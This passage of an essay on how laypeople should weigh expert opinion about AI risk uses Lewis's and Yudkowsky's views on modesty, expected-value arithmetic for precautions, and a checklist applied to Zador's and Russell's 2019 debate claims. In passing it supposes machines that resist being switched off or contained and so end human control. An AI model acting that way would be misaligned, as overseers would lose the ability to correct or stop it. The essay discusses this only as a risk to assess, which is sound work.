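He advises finding the group of experts that fits the question, believing them if they agree, and avoiding confidence in any answer if they don't. He criticizes people who think they have found a reason to ignore the experts. Someone who says that ideology has biased economists, for example, has to explain why it hasn't biased amateurs too.

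Oliver is in much the same position as a layperson listening to Zador and Russell, except that Oliver knows his two experts are equals and knows what they are experts in. Lewis recognises that the main weakness of his method is the difficulty of choosing the right group of experts. One of his examples is a person who asks astronomers whether space travel is possible, because the question seems to be about space, when they should ask people who understand rockets. Neuroscientists may similarly be the wrong group to ask about AI risk as a whole. Lewis suggests working out for yourself which considerations matter and how they fit together, and deferring to experts on how strong each one is. For AI, that would mean asking neuroscientists whether learned goals stay tied to innate drives, and asking security engineers whether people could contain a machine that resisted them.

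He also warns that modest people can mislead each other. Suppose Adam says 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie each privately think 0.4. Their average is 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 out of respect for Adam and reports that figure, the average becomes 0.6, because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. This is one way opinions become correlated. To avoid it, Lewis recommends keeping two numbers, one for how the evidence looks to you and one for what you believe after considering everyone else's opinion. A survey of neuroscientists would be more informative if it asked for the first number.

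Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty in *Inadequacy and modesty*, a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He uses the example of bloggers who said the Bank of Japan was making bad decisions. A modest person would wonder whether the bloggers had missed something the bank's professional economists understood. Yudkowsky thinks people should sometimes trust the critics, because institutions often have poor incentives and nobody is in a position to correct them.

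His deeper objection is that modesty requires people to ignore what they know about their own reasoning. People who are dreaming often believe they are awake. If a third of the people who believe they are awake were dreaming, and that belief were your only evidence, you would have to accept a 33 percent chance that you are dreaming. But you have other evidence that you are awake. In the same way, he argues, someone who has practised careful reasoning needn't assume they are only as reliable as everyone else who claims to reason carefully. He also asks why people who accept modesty feel free to disbelieve in God when most of humanity believes.

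Anyone can claim to be an exception. In *Living in an inadequate world*, Yudkowsky warns that sloppy people will find a broken institution whenever they look for one, and will even find reasons to dismiss physicists on the Higgs boson. Lewis replied in a discussion of his essay that critics of modesty have to show both that outsiders can often do better than the experts and that they can reliably tell when. He said the people he had seen praised as good contrarians were right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. He did credit the community around Yudkowsky with one big success, its early concern about AI. A single success can't show that the method works, but it does make it harder to cite modesty as a reason to ignore that community on AI.

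### Belief and action

Two people can agree on a probability and still disagree about what to do. Bengio made this point by suggesting that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing alignment. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would lose a plane every day. But whether a risk is tolerable also depends on the benefits, and people accept larger risks than that when the benefits are good enough.

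A solution helps only if people use it. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio worried that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous system anyway. Suppose there is a 99.9 percent chance that a solution exists, and a 95 percent chance that everyone who needs to use it will do so if it exists. The chance of success is then 94.9 percent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from people not using the solution, so a dispute about whether engineers can find one would concern only a small part of the risk.

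The exact probability matters when it could change a decision. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a $1 billion precaution would halve its probability. The precaution is worth buying if the probability is above 2 percent. At 10 percent, it prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $5 billion. If ten correlated dismissals lower the probability to 6 percent, the precaution still prevents an expected loss of $3 billion and is worth buying. Ten independent dismissals would lower the probability to 0.6 percent and the prevented loss to $0.3 billion, which is less than the precaution costs.

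In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues suspect that AI-risk researchers use a form of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because damnation would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it might be. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same reasoning would put human extinction from AI ahead of every lesser problem. Richards and colleagues reply that nobody sets priorities this way. People who really accepted the wager would want to stop all AI research or even bomb data centres, and most AI researchers want neither.

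Their objection works against anyone who multiplies a minuscule probability by an unlimited loss. The usual answer is that the case for precautions needs neither. The example above used a limited loss and a probability of 6 percent, and it supported only spending $1 billion. It doesn't support bombing anything, because drastic measures would themselves do enormous harm. Richards and colleagues could answer that the true probability is far below 2 percent, but then they would be disagreeing about the probability, and the comparison with Pascal would add nothing.

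They have a better point when they worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from other problems. The harm from neglecting those problems is part of the cost of the precaution. If that harm were $3 billion, the precaution would cost $4 billion in total and would be worth buying only at a probability above 8 percent. The layperson would then buy it at 10 percent but not at 6, so how much weight the dismissals deserved would matter a good deal.

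### A checklist, applied to Zador and Russell

The same questions apply when AI-risk researchers dismiss an idea. The table below covers two claims from the 2019 debate. Zador claimed that killing people would almost never be a robot's best strategy, and Russell claimed that there was "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into a machine.

| Question | Zador | Russell |
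|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the expert dismiss? | That killing everyone would be a robot's best plan. He left open a robot that nobody could switch off. | That people can specify the right objective in advance. He left open machines that remain unsure of their objective. |
| How likely would the expert be to say this if it were wrong? | Quite likely, since nobody had tested a machine that could out-plan people. | Quite likely, since he was recommending a different method. |
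| Does the stated reason rule out what is at issue? | No. Retaliation deters only a machine that people can still hurt, and gentler ways to stay switched on could also end human control. | No. Companies have often chosen bad objectives, but that doesn't prove nobody could choose a good one. |
| What does the opinion add to the reason? | Little, since the reason makes no use of brain research. | Some, since he knows how AI systems use objectives. |
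| Whose opinions does it overlap with? | LeCun's, since they wrote the essay together. | Those of other AI-risk researchers who make the same argument. |
| Would it change a decision? | Probably not about cheap precautions, since Zador agreed that alignment was important and unsolved. | It might change which safety research to fund. |

With these answers, a layperson might give Zador's dismissal a ratio of about 0.95 on whether people could lose control of AI, which would lower a probability of 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. His dismissal deserves more weight on the narrower question of whether a robot would try to kill everyone. Russell's dismissal is a reason to be less confident in one way of making AI safe. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of a disaster, which also depends on whether the method he preferred would work and whether companies would use it.
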